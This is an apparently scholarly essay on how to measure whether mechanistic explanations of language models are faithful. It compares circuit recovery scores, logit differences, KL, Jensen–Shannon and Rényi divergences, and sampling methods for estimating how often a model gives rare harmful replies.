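The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced both because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model do a task, which CPR rewards. Others wanted to find every part with a strong effect, including parts that make the model worse. CMD suits this second aim because it penalises a circuit for outperforming the model as well as for falling short.

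The two aims call for different circuits. Mueller and colleagues rank connections by signed importance for CPR, so harmful ones come last, and by size of effect, ignoring the sign, for CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, in which different methods also did best on the two measures. A combination of several discovery methods had the strongest CPR scores, while a method that discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the same task did especially well on CMD.

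Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. The step from 50% to 100% of connections covers half the range, while all the circuits up to 1% cover less than a hundredth of it. A random ordering recovers almost nothing with up to half the connections. The straight line from there to full recovery gives it a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, close to the scores Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits.

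### Scores above 100%

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The best method in Mueller and colleagues' tests had a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B on the John-and-Mary task. Measured from the ablated baseline, its circuits' logit difference between the right and wrong names was more than three times the full model's.

Leaving out negative components can produce such scores. Suppose six components each add 1 to the right name's lead, two each subtract 1, and the ablated baseline is zero. The full model's lead is 4. A circuit with only the six helpful components leads by 6, so it recovers 150%. A circuit with only four of the helpful components leads by 4, so it recovers exactly 100% despite omitting half of the eight components. CMD penalises the first circuit but not the second, because the effects of omitting two helpful and two negative components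 cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda called this an unsolved problem and mentioned Conmy and colleagues' proposal to use KL divergence, which penalises deviations in either direction.

Overshoot has had a large effect on the benchmark's rankings. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) reached first place on the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns an ordering of components by training, and for the benchmark it was trained to maximize the logit difference, so high scores are expected. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) compared these circuits with its own on the benchmark's twelve model-task combinations. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. When 1 − CMD was summed over the twelve combinations, so that perfect circuits would score 12, the Hydra circuits scored 9.1 and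 the Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0.

Arora and colleagues point out that very high recovery at some circuit sizes can compensate for poor recovery at others. They propose a second score that measures the share of prompts on which the right answer beats its rival, and gives small circuits more weight. This removes the overshoot but brings back the threshold, since a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep the logit difference but cap recovery at 100%, so a circuit with three times the model's lead gets a perfect score. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats overshoot as an error, so 120% scores the same as 80%, and anything from 200% upwards scores zero. That seems the better choice for judging whether an explanation matches a model.

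### One contrast in the running example

In the running example, the model assigns the direct answer (A) twice the probability of the hedged answer (B), so the log ratio is log 2, or 0.69. The table compares this with the log ratios of A to the refusal (C) and of A to the harmful answer (D).

| Contrast | Model | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.69 | 2.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
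| A against C | 1.80 | 3.86 | 0.26 | 1.80 |
| A against D | 6.40 | 6.80 | 6.09 | 13.31 |

The logit difference between A and B reveals the error in Explanation 1, which top-answer agreement missed. But Explanations 2 and 3 match this difference exactly, even though Explanation 2 more than triples the refusals and Explanation 3 nearly eliminates the harmful answer. An explanation could move any amount of probability from A and B to the other replies without changing the logit difference, as long as it reduced both by the same proportion.

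*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) improves on this by measuring the right answer's margin over whichever other candidate scores highest, instead of over a fixed one. In the running example, the highest-scoring alternative to A is B in the model but C in Explanation 2, so Explanation 2's margin is 0.26 instead of 0.69, which reveals the error. Explanation 3 still passes, because a reply with a probability of one in a thousand is never the highest-scoring alternative.

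### Errors that cancel across prompts

The scores so far are averages over prompts, and averaging can hide errors even in the logit difference between the chosen answers. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and a circuit has 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so recovery is 100%. If only the two answers were possible, the model would give the right one with a probability of 0.95 on both prompts, while the circuit would give it with a probability of 0.998 on one and 0.5 on the other.

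With an ablated baseline of zero, recovery is 1 whether we average before or after dividing, so neither order detects the circuit's errors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the logit differences and then divide, which gives 3/3. Arora and colleagues define recovery for each prompt and then average, which gives the average of 2 and 0. CMD doesn't detect the errors either, because it takes the distance from 1 only after averaging over prompts. Taking the absolute error on each prompt before averaging would detect them, since the circuit is off by 3 on both prompts.

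With more prompts, a smaller overshoot on each is enough to hide a failure. If a circuit's lead is 0 on one prompt in a thousand, an excess of 0.1% on each of the other 999 makes up for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns more generally that an aggregate score can mask failures on individual inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports agreement separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong, which at least keeps high agreement on the many successes from hiding low agreement on the few mistakes.

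### Making the harmful answer one side of the contrast

A defender of the logit difference can reply that researchers can choose which answers to compare. A researcher worried about the harmful answer can compare A with D instead of B. This comparison shows the flaw in Explanation 3, with an error of 6.9. It also suits rare outputs because it uses logarithms, so a thousandfold error adds the same amount whether the answer's probability is 0.5 or 0.001. And it takes much less computation than sampling. Finding a one-in-a-million reply would take about a million samples, but running the model once on the prompt followed by that exact reply gives its probability.

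Researchers already choose safety-relevant targets in this way. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) looks for the circuits behind refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of its targets are activity along a chosen direction inside the model instead of a pair of answers. It counts a circuit as faithful if recovery is at least 85%, and reports values above 100% without clipping them.

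The contrast between A and D detects the error in Explanation 3 only if the score penalises deviations in both directions. Explanation 3 makes the model look safer than it is, so it overshoots the model's logit difference. With a baseline of zero, its recovery is 13.31/6.40, or 208%. A rule with only a lower limit, such as an 85% threshold, would pass it. Capping recovery at 100% would make it count as perfect, and CPR would rank it above an explanation that got the harmful answer exactly right.

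The larger limit is that someone must already know which answer to name. In the earlier example of the bathroom floor, a researcher would have to suspect that the model sometimes recommends mixing two cleaning products, and would also have to anticipate the wording. Harmful advice can take countless forms, and an explanation could be right about one phrasing and wrong about the rest. One can compare groups of replies by their total probabilities, but this requires a list of the group's members or a way of recognising them. (Adding up the logits within each group, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes for singular and plural verbs, gives a different quantity, in which a nearly impossible word counts as much as a common one.)

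With only four replies, a researcher could check every contrast. An explanation that matches the model's probability ratios for A to B, A to C and A to D must have the same distribution as the model, because those three ratios and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determine all four probabilities. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. To check all the contrasts, a researcher then needs a single number that combines the ratios, and must decide how much weight to give each one.

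## Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines the log ratios of all replies into one number, weighting each by how often the model gives that reply. With p for the model's probabilities and q for the explanation's,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / q_i).

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. For Explanation 1 in the running example, the terms are as follows.

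| Reply | Model p | Explanation 1 q | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.405 | −0.243 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.322 | 0.397 |
| C, refusal | 0.099 | 0.019 | 1.651 | 0.163 |
| D, harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.317 |

The total is the average log ratio over the model's replies. If we sampled ten replies from the model, their log ratios would add up to about 3.2 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 24 to 1 that they came from the model rather than Explanation 1.

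The total can't be negative, even though single terms can be, as the first one is. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, so the sum of p_i × log(q_i/p_i) is at most the sum of q_i − p_i, which is zero. The divergence is the negative of that first sum, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, so predicting too many direct answers never fully offsets predicting too few hedged ones.

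Explanation 2 has terms of 0.186, 0.093, −0.122 and 0, which add up to 0.157 nats. KL divergence detects its error, while top-answer agreement and the logit difference between A and B do not. But by KL divergence, Explanation 2 is about twice as good as Explanation 1, even though it more than triples the refusals. The extra refusals count against it only through the probability they take away from A and B.

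### Which distribution supplies the weights

KL divergence changes if we swap the two distributions. Measured from explanation to model, it is 0.228 for Explanation 1 and 0.213 for Explanation 2, so the large gap between them almost disappears. The weights are now the explanation's probabilities, so refusals in Explanation 2 have a weight of 0.339 instead of 0.099.

The difference is greatest when one distribution contains a zero. Suppose an explanation leaves out refusals altogether and scales up the other three replies to compensate. From model to explanation the divergence is infinite, because the refusal term divides by zero. From explanation to model it is only 0.104, because refusals have no weight. Now suppose that an explanation instead puts 10% of its probability on a fifth reply, which the model never gives, and scales down the other four. The divergence from model to explanation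 is 0.105, and in the other direction it is infinite. (A reply with zero weight contributes nothing, since x log x approaches zero as x does.)

The usual direction, from model to explanation, therefore penalises an explanation heavily for leaving out the model's behaviour and only lightly for adding behaviour the model doesn't show. Conmy and colleagues use it for circuits, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses it to test whether simplified internal activity preserves a model's outputs. This direction suits both uses because an explanation is supposed to account for what the model does. It's also convenient, because researchers can estimate it from replies sampled from the model. It differs only by a constant from the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, so an explanation that minimises it is the best available predictor of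 the model's replies.

Circuits rarely assign zero probability, because the softmax gives every token some probability. The adding algorithm puts all its probability on 12, so the KL divergence is infinite for any network that is less than certain of 12. One can replace the zeros with a tiny number, but then the choice of number determines the score. For the explanation without refusals, replacing zero with one in a million makes the refusal term 1.14, and one in a trillion makes it 2.51.

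Computing the KL divergence in both directions can also catch invented behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *D03 — KL Divergence*, the documentation for a set of circuit tests, describes a script that computes both directions and two other measures to check whether a result depends on the choice of measure.

### A symmetric alternative

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, one of those other measures, compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

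JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

For Explanation 1, this gives

| Reply | Average m | p × log(p/m) | q × log(q/m) | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.75 | −0.134 | 0.164 | 0.015 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.19 | 0.137 | −0.069 | 0.034 |
| C, refusal | 0.059 | 0.051 | −0.022 | 0.015 |
| D, harmful answer | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.064 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence for Explanation 2 is 0.044. Swapping p and q gives the same value, so nobody has to choose a direction. The entries in the last column are also never negative, which makes it easier to see where two distributions differ.

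JS divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.693). The average m is always at least half of p, so p/m is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2, and the same is true of q. More intuitively, suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw a reply from the model or from the explanation. JS divergence is the average amount of information the reply gives about how the coin landed, which can't be more than the ln 2 nats in a fair coin toss. The score equals ln 2 when the model and the explanation have no replies in common. Because of this limit, zero probabilities can't make JS divergence infinite, as they can with KL divergence.

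The square root of JS divergence is a true distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. JS divergence itself does not have this property. For example, the divergence between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails is 0.693, but each is only 0.216 from a fair coin, so the route through the fair coin totals 0.432. With square roots, the direct route is 0.833 and the route through the fair coin is 0.929. The property is useful when someone simplifies a model in several steps, because the total distance is at most the sum of the distances of the steps.

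Because JS divergence has a ceiling, it hardly distinguishes an explanation that makes a reply very improbable from one that makes it practically impossible. If an explanation reduces the probability of refusals by another factor of ten, the refusal term in KL divergence grows by 0.228, however small the probability already was, but the refusal term in JS divergence can never exceed 0.034.

Authors use "JS distance" for both the divergence and its square root. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, call their measure the Jensen–Shannon distance but shorten it to JSD, which elsewhere usually stands for the divergence. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a Python library, returns the square root. For Explanation 1, the square root is 0.253, about four times the divergence, so a reader who mistook it for the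 divergence would overestimate the error. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm; with base 2, the divergence is at most 1.

### KL divergence in automatic circuit discovery

KL divergence became common in circuit research partly through a paper by Conmy and colleagues that introduced the ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm. ACDC starts with the model's full graph and works backwards from the output. It applies resample ablation to each edge in turn and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so a flaw in the metric can affect many decisions about which edges to keep.

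Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to the logit difference for two main reasons. First, when they optimised the logit difference for the John-and-Mary task, some circuits overshot the full model, reaching values above 15 compared with its 4.11. KL divergence penalises a circuit for deviating from the model in either direction. Second, KL divergence works for any next-token prediction without someone having to choose which answers to compare.

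Conmy and colleagues also tried making ACDC match the model's logit difference, penalising both excess and shortfall, but found this unstable. Within a single run, the circuit's logit difference could be as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5. When it exceeded the model's, removing a helpful component brought it closer to the target, so ACDC discarded components it would have kept at another point in the run. The result then depended on the order in which ACDC visited the edges. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when the circuit's output distribution matches the model's, so minimising it means matching the model.

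An appendix to "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" reports tests that replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric and measured how well three methods recovered circuits that people had found by hand. The methods were ACDC; Subnetwork Probing, which learns through training which parts of the model to keep; and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks parts by their estimated effect. The tests varied how many edges each method kept and plotted the share of correct edges it found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

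| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task metric | HISP, KL | HISP, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With KL divergence, ACDC did far better on two tasks and slightly better on the third, docstring. The appendix says that switching to the task metric improved ACDC's docstring result, but these figures show a small decline. HISP, however, did better with the task metric on all three tasks, and Subnetwork Probing did better with it on two. The greater-than metric is a difference in probabilities, so only the other two tasks compare KL divergence with the logit difference. This is decent evidence for using KL divergence in ACDC, but much weaker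 evidence for using it in general.

A high AUC also means only that a circuit resembles one that people found, and those circuits are not especially faithful. Conmy and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the full model of 0.078 for the published greater-than circuit, 0.44 for the John-and-Mary circuit and 1.1 for their reconstruction of the docstring circuit. On average, the reconstruction gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one, with a logit difference of −1.6 compared with 0.48 for the full model. ACDC found a docstring circuit with a KL divergence of 0.33, but it has 258 edges, compared with 37 in the reconstruction.

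KL divergence didn't solve the problem of negative components in practice either. ACDC never found the heads that lower the right name's logit when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included several heads missing from the published account. Conmy and colleagues called KL divergence the least flawed metric they had tried, but cautioned that the results varied too much between tasks to support general conclusions.

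*Input swap graphs* describes a method that swaps a component's input between prompts and uses KL divergence to measure how much the next-token distribution changes. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single program to remove edges from GPT-2 small for many tasks, rewarding it for small circuits with low KL divergence from the model.

Even Khadka does not rely on KL divergence alone. Khadka first ranks the edges by their estimated effect and lets the program choose only among the top 3,000. For 18 of the 19 behaviours, this ranking uses a difference in logits or probabilities, so it may exclude an edge that matters only for replies outside the chosen contrast before anyone computes a KL divergence. Ranking by KL divergence can be difficult because such rankings often estimate an edge's effect from the slope of the metric at the full model. KL divergence has its minimum there, so its slope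 is zero. Averaging slopes over several intermediate points, as the method Khadka uses does, can avoid this problem.

### Variation that nobody asked about

Heimersheim and Nanda object that KL divergence also tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". In the earlier John-and-Mary prompt, the model gave "Mary", "the" and "John" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose a circuit preserves the ratio of "Mary" to "John" but gives "the" a probability of 0.6. Its KL divergence is 0.26, not much lower than that of Explanation 1. Someone studying how the model chooses between the names would consider this circuit perfect despite its bad score.

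The altered prompt already removes some of this variation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". If the parts outside the circuit run on the second prompt, they still supply the information that a country should come next, so the circuit has to supply only what differs between the prompts. But two prompts usually differ in more than the feature of interest, and KL divergence includes the effects of all these differences on the output.

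Two further remedies are to compare only a set of candidate replies and to group replies by kind. A useful identity shows what each one discards. If we divide the replies into groups, then

KL(p‖q) = KL between groups + Σ_g p(g) × KL within group g.

The first part compares the total probabilities of the groups. The second compares the proportions inside each group, weighted by how often the model gives a reply from that group. In the John-and-Mary case, with the names as one group and "the" as the other, the whole 0.26 comes from the first part.

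In the running example, we can keep only the direct and hedged answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, or we can merge them into a single group of "answers" alongside the refusals and harmful answers.

| What KL divergence compares | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four replies | 0.317 | 0.157 |
| Only A and B, rescaled | 0.255 | 0 |
| A and B merged, C, D | 0.087 | 0.157 |

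Keeping only A and B makes Explanation 2 look perfect, because it ignores how often the model gives either answer. Merging A and B ignores the difference between direct and hedged answers, which is most of what Explanation 1 gets wrong, so Explanation 1 looks better than Explanation 2. Either choice can be right, depending on whether someone wants to explain how the model words its answers or when it refuses.

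Researchers often restrict the comparison to the most probable tokens, which makes the test easier. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly of early-layer components, was enough to reconstruct the most probable part of the distribution. A circuit could therefore pass a test restricted to this part while lacking much of what the model computes.

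Grouping seems better suited to safety, because people usually care more about kinds of behaviour than exact wording. The greater-than task already does this by adding up the probabilities of all valid years. For free text, however, someone has to define the groups and find a reliable way to sort replies into them. A group called "harmful" can also hide a change from mildly bad advice to lethal advice. Because the two parts of the identity add up to the full divergence, a researcher can report both to show how much of the error concerns the behaviour under study.

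A different remedy leaves the distribution alone and rescales the score. Khadka divides by the KL divergence of an empty circuit, in which every edge carries values from the altered prompt:

f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(empty circuit).

Like recovery for the logit difference, this rescaling makes easy and hard tasks more comparable, because it accounts for how close an empty circuit already is to the model. But it discards the size of the error. A circuit as inaccurate as Explanation 1 scores 0.89 if the empty circuit has a divergence of 3 nats, but only 0.21 if the empty circuit has a divergence of 0.4 nats. Rescaling also doesn't answer the objection about irrelevant variation, which remains in both divergences. A circuit can even earn a high score mainly by reproducing variation that nobody wanted to explain.

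### From one token to a whole reply

Most of these experiments compare distributions over a single next token. For whole replies, the sum in the definition would run over every possible text, which is far too many to list. The identity for groups solves this when we apply it one token at a time, grouping replies by their first token, then by their second, and so on. The result is the chain rule:

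KL(whole replies) = Σ_t E[KL between the next-token distributions at position t].

E stands for the average over the beginnings of replies that the model writes. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, make this practical by sampling replies from the first model, running both models on each, and adding up the exact KL divergence at every position. A simpler method uses only the log ratio of the two probabilities of each sampled reply. Both methods are right on average, but the simpler one is noisier and can give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative. Their method takes no extra computation, because the models calculate the full next-token distributions anyway.

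Small divergences add up over a long reply. An average of 0.006 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 500 tokens, which makes a typical reply about 20 times as probable under the model as under the explanation. The average doesn't show where the errors are, since 499 perfect tokens and one with a divergence of 3 nats would give the same figure.

The calculation works only if the model generated the text before each token. A divergence measured on web pages, or at one chosen position in a prompt, may differ considerably from the average over the model's own replies, and multiplying it by 500 would not give a meaningful total.

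JS divergence has no equally simple rule for combining tokens. For small errors it is about a quarter of KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.006 nats per token corresponds to a JS divergence of about 0.0015. Adding this up over 500 tokens would give 0.75, which is impossible because JS divergence cannot exceed 0.693. For long replies, JS divergence gets close to this ceiling even when the explanation is fairly accurate at each token, so it is no longer useful for comparing explanations. This is probably the best reason to prefer KL divergence for anything longer than a few tokens.

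### Replacement models built from sparse features

Some recent explanations replace parts of a model instead of deleting them. A transcoder is a small network trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as mentions of a certain country. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives them a replacement model that does much of its computation using these features, and they can compare its outputs with the original's.

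Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders whose features can also feed into later layers. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and matched the original's top token on 50% of prompts. They made the test deliberately difficult by keeping only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they froze the attention patterns and added error terms to correct the transcoders' mistakes. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly, but this is no evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee the match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also distinguishes between the replacement with and without these corrections.

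Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report both KL divergence and top-token agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* They studied how Qwen-3 models store facts from a conversation, update them and use them later. For each model, they compared the original with its replacement on 150 prompts, 50 for each of these steps.

| Qwen-3 model (billions of parameters) | Top-token agreement | Average KL divergence (nats) |
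|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

Agreement and divergence together are more informative than either alone. The smallest and largest models each had two mismatches in 150 prompts, but the divergence is three times as high for the largest. The divergences are so low that the mismatches were probably near ties.

These tests are hardly comparable with that of Ameisen and colleagues, although the results look much better than their 50%. Each of Mao and colleagues' prompts ends partway through a fixed data format, where the model fills in the next item, and one of the three steps has only four possible items. Their description of the test also does not make clear whether the replacement models included error terms, which would push the outputs towards a match. They computed KL divergence over only the 100 highest-scoring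 tokens and at one position per prompt, so the figures do not cover improbable tokens or whole replies.

The result also depends on how many layers are replaced at once. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* passes the activity of one layer at a time through its sparse features, measures KL divergence at the output and averages over layers. Ameisen and colleagues replace every layer together, so errors in early layers affect the input of later ones and can grow. A low average from replacing single layers therefore doesn't guarantee a good result when all of them are replaced.

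KL divergence can also disagree with measures of internal accuracy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a simpler replacement for the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, which keeps some of an MLP's neurons and drops the rest. Its KL divergence was high at first, but fell below that of transcoders after the researchers trained a linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons. The transcoders still reproduced the MLPs' activity much more accurately. The researchers conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. This conclusion applies to behaviour as measured by KL divergence, which gives very little weight to outputs the model rarely produces.

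## Rare outputs that a small divergence leaves out

Explanation 3 in the running example understates the probability of the harmful answer by a factor of a thousand, but its other three probabilities are within about 0.1% of the model's. Its KL divergence is calculated as follows.

| Reply | Model p | Explanation 3 q | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.6006 | −0.0010 | −0.0006 |
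| B, hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.3003 | −0.0010 | −0.0003 |
| C, refusal | 0.099 | 0.099099 | −0.0010 | −0.0001 |
| D, harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.908 | 0.0069 |
| Total | | | | 0.0059 |

Explanation 3's divergence is about 27 times lower than Explanation 2's and 54 times lower than Explanation 1's, even though both get the harmful answer exactly right. JS divergence gives the same ranking, with 0.00034 for Explanation 3, 0.044 for Explanation 2 and 0.064 for Explanation 1.

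The log ratio of 6.9 is by far the largest in any of the three explanations, but KL divergence multiplies it by the harmful answer's actual probability, 0.001. An explanation whose only error was understating that probability would have to understate it by a factor of more than 10^68 to score as badly as Explanation 2.

KL divergence correctly measures how hard it is to tell Explanation 3 from the model by looking at ordinary replies. At 0.0059 nats per reply, about 500 replies provide, on average, enough evidence for odds of 20 to 1 against Explanation 3. Almost all of that evidence comes from the harmful replies, each of which changes the odds by a factor of 1,000. About 61% of samples of 500 contain no harmful reply, and in those the evidence slightly favours Explanation 3. An average over typical replies is therefore a poor way to judge whether an explanation accounts for the harmful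 ones.

JS divergence is even less sensitive. Suppose an explanation leaves out an event of probability p and scales up the other probabilities to compensate. The average of the two distributions gives the event probability p/2, so the model's probability is twice the average, and the event contributes ½ × p × ln 2, or about 0.35p. The other terms nearly cancel. For the harmful answer, this comes to 0.00035. Explanation 3, which gives that answer a probability of one in a million, scores 0.00034, so JS divergence barely distinguishes it from an explanation that leaves the answer out.

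### What a small total allows

A low KL divergence does limit how wrong an explanation can be about any one event. By the identity for groups of replies, merging all replies into two groups, "harmful" and "other", cannot increase the divergence, because it only removes the part within groups, which is never negative. If a is the model's total probability of a harmful reply and b is the explanation's,

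a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(p‖q).

Suppose a model produces harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, and an explanation's total divergence from the model is 0.01 nats, which would be an excellent score for a circuit. The explanation's harmful rate can still be anywhere from about 1.7 in 100 million to about 1.35%, so it could understate the model's rate about 60,000-fold or overstate it about 13-fold. Both extremes are possible because an explanation can match the model's relative probabilities among harmful outputs and among harmless ones, so that all the divergence comes from how it splits probability between the two groups.

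For small a and b, the left side is roughly a × (b/a − 1 − log(b/a)). To guarantee that the explanation predicts at least half the model's harmful rate, the total divergence must be below about 0.19a, which is 0.00019 nats for a rate of one in a thousand and 0.00000019 for one in a million. Published circuits have much larger divergences. The greater-than circuit averaged 0.078 nats, and on a prompt with that divergence, the predicted rate of a one-in-a-thousand event could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%.

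### Scores aimed at the event

The most direct remedy is to compare the event's probability under the model with its probability under the explanation. If E is a set of replies, such as all those that a judge would call harmful, the event log ratio is log(P(E)/Q(E)), where P is the model's distribution and Q is the explanation's. It is 6.9 for Explanation 3 and zero for the other two. Unlike the logit difference between A and D, it doesn't require a second answer and can cover any number of wordings.

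When nobody has specified the event in advance, one can look for the largest log ratio of the model's probability to the explanation's over all outputs. If no single output is more than twice as probable under the model as under the explanation, then no set of outputs is either, including harmful sets that nobody thought of.

Rényi divergences lie between this and KL divergence. For an order α above 1,

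D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ_i p_i × (p_i/q_i)^(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence, and as α grows, it approaches the largest value of log(p/q). Higher orders give more weight to outputs where p/q is large.

| Score | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.317 | 0.157 | 0.0059 |
| JS divergence | 0.064 | 0.044 | 0.00034 |
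| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Rényi divergence, order 3 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 3.45 |
| Largest log(p/q) | 1.65 | 0.31 | 6.91 |
| Log ratio of the harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 6.91 |

At order 2, Explanation 3 is already much worse than Explanation 2, and at order 3 it is the worst of all. The guarantee improves too. With an order-2 divergence of 0.01 and a true harmful rate of 0.001, the explanation can understate the rate at most 12-fold instead of 60,000-fold. (Explanation 2 looks good in every row partly because its main error is to predict too many refusals. Swapping p and q would reveal this.)

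The largest log ratio is prone to false alarms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains many that make no sense after a given prompt. If the model gives one of them a probability of 10^−12 and a circuit gives it 10^−16, the log ratio is 9.2, higher than for the harmful answer in Explanation 3. One can ignore outputs below a minimum probability, but the choice of minimum then determines which rare outputs count. Rényi divergence of order 2 is much less affected because this token adds only 10^−8 to the sum.

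A computer can calculate all these scores exactly for a single next token, but for whole replies it usually has to estimate them from samples, which adds noise. Half of the order-2 sum for Explanation 3 comes from the harmful answer. A small sample of replies will usually miss that answer and give an estimate of about zero, so the score fails to detect the kind of rare output it was meant to catch.

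The event log ratio is also noisy. If h sampled replies from the model and k from the explanation are harmful, its standard error is about √(1/h + 1/k). With ten of each, the 95% interval for the ratio extends by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. Getting ten harmful replies takes about 10,000 draws from the model but ten million from Explanation 3. Rejecting Explanation 3 takes far fewer draws, because 10,000 draws from it without a harmful reply would imply that its rate is probably below 0.0003, while the model's is about 0.001.

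No published work seems to use these scores to test a circuit or another mechanistic explanation. Recent circuit studies, such as those by Geng and colleagues and Khadka, still rely on KL divergence and on differences in logits or probabilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes KL divergence as widely used for comparing outputs before and after an intervention. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023), a paper on image models, does use Rényi divergence, but to guarantee that small disturbances leave the top-ranked entry unchanged, which has little to do with the distribution's tail.

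### Counting rare replies

Any test for a rare event needs the model's own rate of that event as a reference. If the event has probability p, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be about 3/p, which is 3,000 draws for a one-in-a-thousand reply and 3 million for a one-in-a-million reply.

Measuring an event's rate takes more draws than seeing the event once. For n draws and an event of probability p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100/p draws. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest about a million draws for an event of probability one in 100,000, which would produce ten occurrences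 on average.

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by sampling from a different model that gives harmful replies more often, then correcting for the difference. If s(x) is the second model's probability of reply x, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ_i h(x_i) × p(x_i)/s(x_i).

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful replies in half of its runs, and the original model is 500 times less likely to give each of those replies. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/500, and the average over all runs is 0.001.

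Angell and colleagues build such unsafe models by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Here the vector makes the model less likely to refuse. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but the original model may hardly ever write those replies, which makes the correction noisy. They therefore blend the unsafe model with the original, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and tune these settings on 10% of the queries. The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

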